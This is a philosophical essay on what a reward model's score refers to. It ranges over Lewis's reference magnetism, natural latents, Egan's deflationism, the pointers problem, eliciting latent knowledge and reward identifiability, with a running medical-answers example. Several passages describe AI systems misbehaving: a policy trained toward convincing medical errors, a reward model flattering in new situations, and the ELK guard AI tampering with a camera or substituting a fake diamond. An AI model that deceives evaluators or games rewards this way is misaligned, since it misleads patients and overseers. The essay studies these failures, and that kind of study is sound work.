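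Lewis applies this to a puzzle from Kripke. Someone who has only ever added small numbers might have been "quadding", which gives the same results as adding until one of the numbers passes some limit, and after that always gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both. Lewis says that the person means to add, because adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Adding is the default interpretation, so someone could mean to quadd only if they said or thought something that made adding a bad fit.

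Suppose, similarly, that a reward model gave high scores to helpful answers in every situation that came up in training. Its score fits the property of being helpful, but it also fits the property of being helpful in the situations seen in training and flattering in all others. The training history doesn't settle which property the score is about, because rewarding either one would have produced the same loss. On Lewis's theory, the score is about helpfulness unless something counts against that interpretation, such as an internal check that detects unfamiliar situations and switches the network to rewarding flattery.

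On this view, a reward model can make a kind of mistake that selection alone could not identify. If the model occasionally gives a high score to flattery in a new situation, the score is still about helpfulness, but mistaken. If it rewards flattery in nearly every new situation, the simple interpretation requires attributing so many errors to the model that the disjunctive one may be better overall. Eligibility settles what the score is about when the evidence is balanced, but it gives no assurance about how the model will behave.

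Approval is a harder rival to rule out than this made-up disjunction. "What raters approve of" has no clause about training, and it applies to new situations as easily as to old ones. It also fits the medical-answers case better than accuracy does. Lewis calls the terms of trade between fit and eligibility vague, but measuring both in bits, as statisticians do when they compare models by description length, gives a sense of scale. The gap in average loss between the accuracy-only score and the one fitted to approval, 0.42 against 0.20, comes to about 0.32 bits per recorded choice, or 320 bits over 1,000 choices. To make up for this, accuracy would need a description more than 320 bits shorter than approval's, and more than 3,200 bits shorter after 10,000 choices. By this measure, naturalness can decide between interpretations that fit about equally well, but it can't make up for a consistently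 worse fit, because the penalty grows with each choice.

A defender of accuracy could avoid this problem by explaining the model's mistakes. The score would then be an estimate of accuracy that is too high for convincing errors because the model learned from raters who believed them. The principle of charity allows this interpretation, since the model was in effect trained under deceptive conditions. But, like Fodor's defence of accuracy, the interpretation becomes less plausible if the model itself can distinguish the errors from the truths.

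Philosophers disagree about how much of this Lewis believed. Schwarz, in *Against Magnetism* (2013), argues that there is no evidence Lewis thought objective naturalness helped to fix the meanings of words, and finds that view unattractive in any case. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* takes the middle position that naturalness matters only because it affects what it is rational to believe and want. That would limit what eligibility can do for reward models, since naturalness would then have little bearing on the score of a system with no beliefs or wants.

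### Where naturalness comes from

Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Williams (2005) argued that this proposal has severe limitations, and he later wrote that he had no idea what a definition of shoes or string in terms of microphysics would look like. Counting the properties of biology and other sciences as fully natural too would shorten the definitions, but he doubts that this would extend to artefacts or thick ethical concepts. If it didn't, the measure would not rank the properties that a reward model is supposed to capture.

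Alignment researchers have looked for a measure of naturalness that depends on prediction instead of physics. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away, so a small summary contains everything useful for predicting the rest of the world. If so, many different minds in the same environment should arrive at roughly the same summaries, which would be their shared concepts.

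Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result of this kind. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable things but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: the observable parts are independent of one another once the latent is known.
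2. Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to recover the latent.

Suppose someone tosses a coin once to choose French or English for two letters, then tosses it again for each letter to choose white or blue paper. The language is a natural latent because we can learn it from either letter (redundancy) and, once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the second letter from the first (mediation). The language together with the first letter's paper colour meets mediation but not redundancy, because we can't learn that colour from the second letter. A constant meets redundancy trivially but not mediation, because we could still learn the second letter's language from the first.

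Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a natural latent is a function of any other latent that mediates between the same parts. In the example of the letters, Bob may think in quite different terms from Alice, but if his latent fully explains why the letters go together, it must include their language, because that is what they have in common. So Alice can be sure that her concept is recoverable from his. The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole of either letter as his latent, since each mediates, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each letter alone reveals her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

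The theorem allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

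The theorem has a less comfortable consequence in the medical-answers case. Suppose that two separate panels of 1,000 raters judge each answer. We can almost always tell which of the four kinds an answer is from one panel's approval rate, because 1,000 verdicts are enough to distinguish even rates of 95% and 90%. Once we know the kind, we can learn nothing more about one panel's verdicts from the other's. The natural latent over the two panels is therefore the kind of answer, or equivalently how likely raters are to approve of it.

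Accuracy is not a natural latent here. We can infer it from either panel, but knowing it doesn't make the panels independent. If we know only that an answer is wrong, a high approval rate in one panel suggests that the answer is convincing, and so predicts a high rate in the other.

If we replace the second panel with the medical records of 1,000 patients who followed the answer, and their recovery depends only on whether it was accurate, then the raters and the records have only accuracy in common, so accuracy becomes the natural latent. On this approach, whether a property is natural depends on which parts of the world it connects. Ratings alone favour approval, but a language model's pretraining is probably more favourable to accuracy, since the model has to predict textbooks and case reports as well as people's reactions to them.

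The theorem also has demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observable parts and divide them up the same way, and Bob's latent must account for everything that connects the parts. Some sets of observations have no natural latent at all. When one does exist, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains its information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to learn which words refer to which latents in order to communicate.

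As evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already identified most of the candidate meanings. They also cite researchers' success in merging separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues that found similar internal representations in different networks. Gröger and colleagues have since corrected for chance correlations and found that much of that similarity disappeared. The comparisons also concern how networks group images and texts in general, so even a strong result would leave open whether networks converge on a concept such as harm.

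### Whether values attract reference

Magnetism is most convincing for scientific terms. Williams discusses Newton's word "mass", which fitted both what physicists now call rest mass and the sum of rest mass and kinetic energy. We take Newton to have been talking about rest mass, apparently because it is more significant in physics.

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, used the same idea to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, "right" could refer to that property on both Earth and Twin Earth, and people on the two planets would then be disagreeing about the same thing.

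Critics doubt that any moral property is natural enough to attract reference in this way. By Lewis's measure, maximising happiness and conforming to Kant's categorical imperative both have enormously long definitions, and it isn't obvious that rightness has a shorter definition than either. The more the two planets differ in how they use the word, the stronger the attraction would have to be. But if the attraction were very strong, it would be hard to explain how people refer to nearby properties, such as being customary or legal.

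*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains the stability of "wrong" without relying on naturalness. On Williams's account, the best interpretation makes people substantively reasonable, meaning they respond to good reasons and are not merely consistent. People on both planets use "wrong" to decide what to avoid and whom to blame. If wrongness is what gives people reason to avoid an action and to blame those who do it, then taking both words to refer to wrongness makes both groups as reasonable as possible. The account starts from moral assumptions, so someone with no moral views couldn't use it to work out what "wrong" refers to. It also seems to require a subject who avoids actions and blames people on the basis of reasons, which a reward model does not do.

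*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a problem, close to Eklund's, that no theory of reference would remove. Even if we knew all the truths about what is right in our sense and what is right in a rival community's sense, we would still have to decide which to consult when choosing what to do. A company faces a parallel question when it decides whether to train a policy on a particular score. Learning that magnetism made the score refer to goodness wouldn't answer that question, because the score would still rank convincing errors above unwelcome truths.

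Some values are more plausibly natural properties than others. Accuracy is a plausible candidate because so many other facts depend on it. Deceit and injury may be too, since they have similar effects in many different settings. A person's overall ranking of outcomes, which weighs kindness against honesty and both against freedom, is much less likely to be a natural property. Approval has the advantage of fitting the scores, but it is not especially simple either. The company's raters follow its instructions and have limited medical knowledge, so a full description of what they approve of would be long.

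### Best by whose standards?

If definitions in physical terms are hopeless, one could measure naturalness by definitions in a human language instead. "Honest" and "harmful" would then be highly eligible, because English has a word for each. Williams finds this arbitrary. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call "green". A theory based on English would wrongly bias the interpretation of "vert" towards the English colour. It would also explain reference partly by what English words already refer to.

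In the project MetaEthical.AI, June Ku wants to define an AI's utility function by a formal procedure that works out people's values from their brains. The procedure combines David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person's values are then those that the best such explanation attributes to them. Ku accepts that any practical AI would have to estimate these values from ordinary evidence about people, but thinks it should have an exact concept of what it is estimating.

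The procedure also needs a test for when a state is about the outside world. Ku holds that the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states. A system represents something further when interpreting its states as about "the cause of these sensations" explains its reasoning better than interpreting them as about "these sensations". By that standard, a reward model's score could be about accuracy if the network treated approval as evidence of something else, for instance by discounting it where raters were badly informed. If the network only predicted approval, the score would be about approval.

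One critic replied to Ku by asking who an explanation is supposed to be better for. An intelligence that could predict every particle in a brain would not need to explain people in terms of beliefs and desires. The critic would want such an intelligence to model people by people's own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. What an AI concludes about human values also depends on the surroundings in which it observes people. An AI that first met people whose brains were wired to a pleasure machine might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states, while one that first met prehistoric people might conclude that they value nutritious food.

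Ku answers that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role, even if some observer could do without the concepts. That seems right as far as it goes, since temperature is useful to us whether or not a perfect predictor would need it. But it doesn't fully answer the critic, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give fit, simplicity and rationality when choosing an interpretation. In the medical-answers case, an interpreter who gave rationality more weight might conclude that the raters value accuracy and are easily fooled, while one who gave fit more weight might conclude that they value reassurance. Using the raters' own standards would help only if we could learn those standards without first interpreting the raters.

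### Extending a value to new cases

Lewis's remark about going on in the same way is convincing for sums but less so for values, because people who agree on familiar cases can each sincerely go on in the same way and still disagree about a new one. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares this problem with generalisation in machine learning, where a network has to apply what it learned to cases unlike its training data. Philosophers do something similar when they propose a principle that fits people's judgements about familiar cases, test it on strange ones, and revise the principle or the judgements until the two agree.

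Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this question, but people could still care a great deal that an AI extends them in *our* way, even though nobody can say exactly what that is. He therefore asks for AI systems that do "human-like" philosophy and leaves open whether that philosophy is also correct. If he is right, teaching a system to extend ethical concepts is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics, where very different minds might converge.

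This counts against relying on naturalness to pick the right extension. An interpreter who looked for the simplest property behind people's judgements about honesty might settle on never leaving anyone with a false belief. Yet many people would call a doctor honest even if he let a patient stay too hopeful because the patient had asked not to hear the figures. The simplest property that roughly fits the familiar cases would then give the wrong result in new ones, and the result would be wrong only because people wouldn't endorse it.

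Carlsmith thinks this matters most for manipulation. An AI that can predict how people will react to every possible wording can do something no parent, teacher or advertiser could, so human practice offers little guidance on what it may say. Often it couldn't ask people either, because some cases would be too complicated for them to follow, and in others it would know that their answer depended on how it worded the question. Ratings have the same weakness, because a message that manipulated a rater would probably also win the rater's approval.

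He doesn't think an AI's concepts have to match ours exactly. A system guided by something close to honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still behave honestly in every case that matters. The concept only needs to be robust to as much optimisation as the system actually applies to it. Many borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. Manipulation is an exception because its unclear cases may be common and serious.

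Carlsmith adds that when two philosophers disagree about a new case, it isn't always clear whether they started with different concepts or extended the same concept in different ways. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a new kind of message that most people, on reflection, would call manipulative. Its scores on familiar messages would be the same whether it had extended our concept of honesty badly or applied schmonesty correctly.

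## The view that reward models have no content of their own

The theories so far are all attempts to find something in a reward model, its training or its surroundings that makes its score about accuracy, approval or goodness. A deflationist doubts that there is anything to find. Some deflationists think the score means only what people use it to mean, as with the marks on a ruler. Others think questions about its meaning are pointless, because what happens to patients depends only on which answers score highly and how hard the company trains a policy on those scores.

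### Meaning on loan from people

A line on a ruler means 10 centimetres because manufacturers and users treat it that way. Philosophers call this derived content and contrast it with original content, which a state has without anyone assigning it. A person's thought about lunch seems to have original content, since nobody had to decide what it would be about.

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is the best-known argument that computer programs don't have original content. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside can't tell his replies from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. As *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) presents the argument,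 adding cameras and microphones wouldn't help, because their signals would be just more Chinese.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Codebreakers sometimes decipher lost languages, but they already know another language and a good deal about the world.

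Harnad's problem doesn't apply directly to reward models, because he was writing about programs that combine symbols by explicit rules, and he didn't count neural networks among them. He hoped networks would help solve the problem by learning which features of an image distinguish a horse from a donkey, and so connecting the word "horse" to horses. But a reward model that receives only text has no images to learn from. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that Searle aimed his argument at networks as well as rule-based programs.

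Someone could calculate a reward model's score for a medical answer by hand from its weights without learning anything about medicine. This shows at most that the calculation doesn't require understanding. On many theories of content, including teleosemantics, a state can have content even in a system that understands nothing, so a deflationist needs a further reason to reject those theories.

Derived content can still be true or false. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank sends automated messages addressed to "Samuel", and each message refers to one of them, although no employee had either man in mind. A shared arrangement between the bank and its customers settles which man is meant. Similarly, a thermostat's reading can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. On this design-intention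 account, the names a chatbot uses refer because its developers set out to design it to give true and relevant answers, and succeeded.

The paper offers this as an alternative to Steffen Koch's view that a model's design ensures that it keeps using names as its training texts did. Koch's view is a version of Kripke's chain of speakers. The paper objects that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count the word "and" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence. The objection also seems too quick, since Othello-GPT learned about the board by predicting moves. But developers' intentions could give a model's outputs meaning even if Koch were right.

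The account is easy to apply to the medical-answers case. The company meant the score to measure how good an answer is, so a score of 2.20 for a convincing error is wrong despite the raters' approval, just as a length read from a ruler with its marks too close together is wrong.

However, the score's content then has little to do with the network. Suppose the company sells a copy to a market-research firm that wants to know which answers patients will like. The 2.20 that was wrong at the company is right at the firm. Knowing who owns the model helps predict who will complain about it, but not how it will score the next answer.

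Some philosophers think that all content is derived in this way. They argue that natural selection built human brains much as engineers build machines, so even a thought about lunch gets its content from the functions brains evolved to perform. If they are right, being derived doesn't make a reward model's content less real, though it may still be much simpler than a person's.

### When the makers have no settled intention

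The message to Samuel has a clear referent because everyone at the bank would agree whose account it concerned. A company's staff may not agree about what a reward model is for. Suppose the medical director wants accurate answers and the commercial director wants returning customers. If the model scores a convincing error above an unwelcome truth, that is a mistake by the medical director's standard but a success by the commercial director's. They could agree that the score should measure "good answers", but they would still disagree about what "good" means. The company could try to settle the question by looking at which reward models it has selected, but then selection would determine the content, rather than anyone's intention.

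Developers also use reward models precisely when they can't write down what makes an answer good. The company might never have considered whether a frightened patient should hear a survival rate. A defender could say that the score is about whatever the staff would want if they thought it through. The score's content would then depend on a discussion that nobody has held, and the result of that discussion might change with the order in which the staff considered cases.

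The account is even harder to apply if another model does the judging. The company might intend the score to measure how good an answer is, as far as the AI judge can recognise this, and then the score is wrong whenever the judge is fooled. Or it might intend the score to predict the judge's verdict, so that fooling the judge causes no error. If the staff never considered the difference, they have no intention that settles it. If another company built the judge as a general assistant, the judge's developers may have had no intentions about medical answers.

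### A gap between two functions

The philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary account of mental representation doesn't depend on makers' intentions. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes it as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan writes about brains and cognitive science, but her argument extends naturally to reward models.

Egan says in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a theory of how a brain does something should describe the mathematical function it computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the relevant facts about the environment. For example, part of the visual system computes how quickly light intensity changes across an image. Sharp changes tend to occur at the edges of objects, which is why the calculation helps people find edges. Scientists may add that a certain state represents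 an edge, but Egan calls this a gloss, an informal description that lets them classify what the system does as accurate or mistaken.

On Egan's view, the frog's visual state has no single correct content. A scientist might interpret it as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain how the frog survives, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, quote her claim that a theory which uses content in this way "incurs no explanatory debt", which means philosophers don't have to explain what really makes the state about food.

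One reader objected that Egan already interprets the system by starting with capacities such as catching prey or seeing an object's shape. Egan accepts that scientists describe what they want to explain in these terms, but denies that their explanation must use them too. A company can likewise start by asking why its assistant misleads patients, without assuming that anything inside the assistant has content.

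Machine learning researchers already talk in a similar way. Landau and Keren observe that engineers normally use "representation" for any internal encoding that helps a model with its task, without asking what fixes its content. They think this is fine for engineering purposes.

In the medical-answers case, a deflationist of Egan's sort would describe two functions. One gives the scores in the table, and the other gives the scores the company would like. They differ, but neither is mistaken. The first function is enough to work out what training will do. If developers penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model, as they often do, the policy that best balances score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

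starting probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that on every question the starting policy gives an accurate answer 60% of the time, a convincing error 10% and a clumsy error 30%, and that the truth is unwelcome on a third of questions. This gives the same shares as the original table.

| Policy | Accurate when the truth is welcome | Accurate when the truth is unwelcome | Accurate overall |
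|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 92% | 49% | 78% |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 96% | 14% | 69% |

Training with the stronger penalty makes the assistant more accurate overall, although it already does worse on questions with unwelcome answers. Halving the penalty loses half of the overall gain, because convincing errors then dominate its answers to those questions. The company can conclude from this that it should keep the penalty high or change the reward, without deciding what the score is about. I think this is the best argument for treating content as unnecessary.

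The argument assumes there is a fact about which function a system computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, says Egan hasn't yet explained how she would deal with cases where this is indeterminate. A simple circuit, for instance, computes "and" if we read high voltages as 1 and low ones as 0, but "or" if we read them the other way round. For a reward model, developers have chosen how the hardware encodes numbers, and the training algorithm treats larger numbers as better. That is probably enough to fix the function, but this answer relies on designers and users, much as the derived-content view does.

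### What a claim about content could predict

If developers had a list of the scores for every possible text, they would learn nothing more about new inputs by calling the score "about approval", because the list would already include those inputs.

But it wouldn't tell them what happens when they edit the network. Two reward models could both produce the scores in the medical table but compute them differently. The first determines whether an answer is accurate and whether it is appealing, then combines the two. The second has a separate detector for each of the four kinds of answer. Switching the first model's accuracy state from "wrong" to "accurate" while it processes a convincing error would raise the score from 2.20 to 2.94. The same edit couldn't be made to the second model, because it has no accuracy state. A deflationist who says that only the function from inputs to scores matters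 leaves out this difference. Egan's account covers it because she includes the algorithm and internal structures, and a full description of these would predict the result of every edit.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that even Egan's kind of theory leaves out something scientists need. He relies on a study of macaque brain cells that respond to faces, in which Chang and Tsao described each face by 25 measures of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds performed the same calculation, a dot product, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Since the calculation was the same, Heemskerk concludes that the researchers told the cells apart by their content.

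The last layer of a reward model also computes a dot product, between the hidden state and a list of weights. By Heemskerk's reasoning, a model that scored accuracy and one that scored approval could perform the same calculation and differ only in content. Egan could reply that different weights make it a different function. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has its weights, and we can make sense of them only by knowing which features of a face they correspond to. But Egan's theory already includes facts about which outside features go with which internal states, so it isn't clear that Heemskerk's example needs content as well.

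Heemskerk's discussion of decoding is more useful for reward models. Researchers can often extract information from brain activity that the rest of the brain can't use. He cites work by Grootswagers and colleagues in which only some of the information that researchers could decode was statistically related to behaviour. He therefore limits a state's content to what later parts of the system can decode. If a reward model's final hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the last layer computes the score from just one weighted sum of them, developers could change the state in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A probe might find information about accuracy in one of those directions even though the score doesn't depend on it.

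A realist about content can also point out that nobody can check every score. Developers can use the weights to score any text they think of, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^2,500 possible texts of 500 tokens. Saying what the score is about is then a short way to predict the scores nobody has checked. If it is about approval, convincing errors should outscore unwelcome truths about dentistry, even if the training data contained no dentistry. If it is about accuracy, the truths should usually score higher, and supplying better evidence should correct many of the exceptions.

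The deflationist can make the same predictions by saying that the score *tracks* approval, or that it tracks accuracy when the evidence is good. These are guesses about the function, and the textbook test checks one of them, since an answer preceded by a textbook passage is just another input. Saying that the score is *about* accuracy predicts less, because a state can be about accuracy and still be wrong most of the time. To get a prediction, the realist has to add how reliable the state is and what would correct it, and the prediction seems to come mostly from these additions.

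*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a way to bring the two sides closer by arguing that, in at least some cases, a state's content is captured by its role as a variable in a simplified causal model of the system. For the medical company, such a model might contain one variable for accuracy and another for appeal, both of which affect the score. The variables need not correspond to particular neurons, and setting one might mean replacing a whole part of the network's calculation. If the simplified model predicts the results of such edits, then "accuracy" is a useful name for one of its variables. If no simple model containing accuracy or approval predicts them, neither label will help the company much.

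Such experiments may still not show which of two labels is correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports a criticism of a method that repeatedly removes from a network's activations the information a simple classifier could use to detect a property. According to the critic, this method can't distinguish the intended content from a confounding one. Removing "accurate" might also remove "sounds like a textbook", and the score would fall whichever one it depended on. Developers could separate the two by testing answers that sound like a textbook but are wrong. If two labels led to the same predictions for every text and every edit, a realist could still insist that only one was correct, but the company would have no reason to treat the model differently.

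## Can judgements about value teach a model about value itself?

A rater who approves of a medical answer usually means to judge the answer, not to describe her own reaction to it. She would withdraw her approval if she learned that the advice was wrong, because she wants the patient to get well. She is trying to report what is valuable, using the evidence she has. Theories of content differ on whether a model trained on such reports can learn what is valuable or only what raters judge to be valuable.

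### Values about things nobody observes

Wentworth describes this problem in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One world has a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. He would much prefer the world without it, but he may not notice it in the pictures and so may rank the two worlds alike. If some pictures do show mass graves, those pictures probably come from news reports, and he ranks those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

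Wentworth agrees that the AI should go by what is really happening, not by what a person notices, but he points out that people also value things that may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts actually to be happy, and if there are none, it is unclear what an AI that went by the facts should do for her. Similarly, people care about friends, trees and cars, which they infer from what they see and hear, so in statistical terms these are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People's values are about how things really are, but people describe those things using concepts from their own models, and some of those concepts may match nothing real.

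Most people also value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. They can do this because choosing well only requires comparing the parts of the world that the choice would change, not working out how good the whole world is. Their choices therefore reveal nothing about how much they value everything else.

### Two models that fit the same ratings

Let Z be the state of the world, U(Z) how good that state is by the rater's own values, and O what the rater sees. She can't observe Z, so she judges by her expectation:

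J(O) = E[U(Z) | O] = Σ U(z) × P(z | O)

The sum runs over the possible states z, and P is how likely she thinks each one is. Two models can predict her judgements. One contains her values U and her beliefs P, and combines them as the formula does. The other contains only J, a function from what she sees to the judgement she gives. They agree on every judgement she could make, so no number of ratings can distinguish between them.

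A model of U and a model of J give different results when they have evidence that she lacks. Suppose she values an accurate answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and a convincing answer leaves her 80% sure that it is accurate. Both models predict that she will rate it 0.8. If the model of U is also given a clinical trial showing that the answer is wrong, it can combine U with this evidence and value the answer at 0. A model of J alone would still give 0.8.

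Working back from J to U is also a problem in algebra. Each thing she sees gives one equation, and the unknowns are the values U(z). Another function U′ fits her judgements just as well if, for every O,

Σ [U′(z) − U(z)] × P(z | O) = 0

For example, if she thinks two conditions equally likely whatever she sees, we could raise the value of one by 5 and lower the value of the other by 5 without changing any of her judgements. Similarly, if U is the sum of one term for the people her choices affect and another for everybody else, including the strangers, the second term cancels out of every comparison she makes.

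The derivation assumes a rater who reasons perfectly, knows her own values and reports them without noise. The pointers problem therefore arises even without human bias, although bias makes it worse.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known statement of the problem for neural networks. It describes an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Some plans would look good because they replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI's prediction network must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show.

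The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on easy cases, where people know the answer, and hope that it generalises to hard ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, for instance, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault.
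- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

If people judge every training case correctly, both reporters have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

The medical company would face the same choice if it removed the unwelcome truths and convincing errors from its data. Removing them would eliminate the advantage approval had in the full table without giving accuracy an advantage.

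Developers could also try to favour the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how this could fail. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider after watching the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without telling anyone what the state represented.

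These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and his co-authors reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. In the announcement *ARC's first technical report*, the centre says the core difficulty is mapping an AI's model of the world to a person's. Work on natural latents is one attempt to show that such a mapping exists.

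### What more data leaves open

Ambiguity in a learned reward is sometimes harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions fit equally well even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data including demonstrations and comparisons, and how the remaining ambiguity affects the reward's uses. For instance, the medical company's comparisons don't determine how scores on different questions relate. This wouldn't affect a policy that only chooses among answers to a given question. But if the company also used the scores to decide which questions to pass to a doctor, an arbitrary difference in scores could determine whose questions reached one.

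The ambiguity is much worse if we don't know what mistakes the raters make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which gives what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. Applied to the medical raters, who approve of convincing errors and often reject unwelcome truths, their argument allows all of these explanations:

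- The raters want accurate answers and are easily fooled.
- They want exactly what they approve of, and they choose perfectly.
- They want the opposite of what they approve of, and they always choose as badly as possible.
- They want nothing in particular and would click this way whatever they wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever reward function it is given. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

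Choosing the simplest explanation tends to favour the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The last three explanations need little more than a description of the raters' behaviour, whereas the first also needs a theory of how people are fooled. Simplicity also can't exclude an explanation that reverses both the sensible reward function and the planner, because reversing them adds very little to the program. This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

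Their result resembles Lewis's sinister interpretation, except that the person's planning is perverse instead of their beliefs. Their remedy resembles his principle of charity. They say an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning that no observation can supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

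Some alignment researchers reject the division into reward and planner. They think a disposition to choose ice cream is already a way of valuing it, and that nobody hates ice cream but always acts against that hatred. This seems right about people, and it would rule out the reversed explanation. But it is an assumption about how human minds work, and even with it we couldn't tell whether the raters want accuracy and are fooled or just want what they approve of.

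### Means mistaken for ends

Even a rater who is never fooled can teach a reward model the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

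In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards that are likely to follow. People's choices often depend on value, but the usual formula for fitting a reward model assumes that they depend only on the reward in the sequences being compared. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single steps from the same starting point and take future rewards into account correctly. They show that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is exactly the value plus a constant.

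A small confusion of this kind can do great harm. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps on average to leave an ordinary state. It then spends one step in an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to the start. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 because it leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 1 a step, while completing rounds earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

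The medical raters might similarly approve of answers that recommend a blood test because tests lead to diagnoses. A policy trained on their approval could then recommend tests to everyone. Marklund and colleagues prove their results about severe harm only for a three-state example like the one above, and they expect real learned rewards will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the example shows that even if raters made no factual errors, the score might not be about what they value for its own sake.

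### What a single score can hold

The cases so far have had one set of values to recover, but with many raters there may be none. Suppose that people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, which can happen when different groups of raters have different but consistent rankings. A score that fitted the first two preferences would put A well above C, so it couldn't fit the third. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

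Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's avoidable loss is exactly the sum of the loss from treating different answers as the same and the loss from preferences that no single score could fit. A more detailed internal representation reduces the first loss but tends to increase the second, because it reveals preference cycles that a cruder representation hid. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The best attainable fit still doesn't get worse with more detail, since a model could always ignore the extra distinctions. The result limits what "the raters' values" can refer to, because if the raters' preferences form a cycle, they share no single ranking of the answers.

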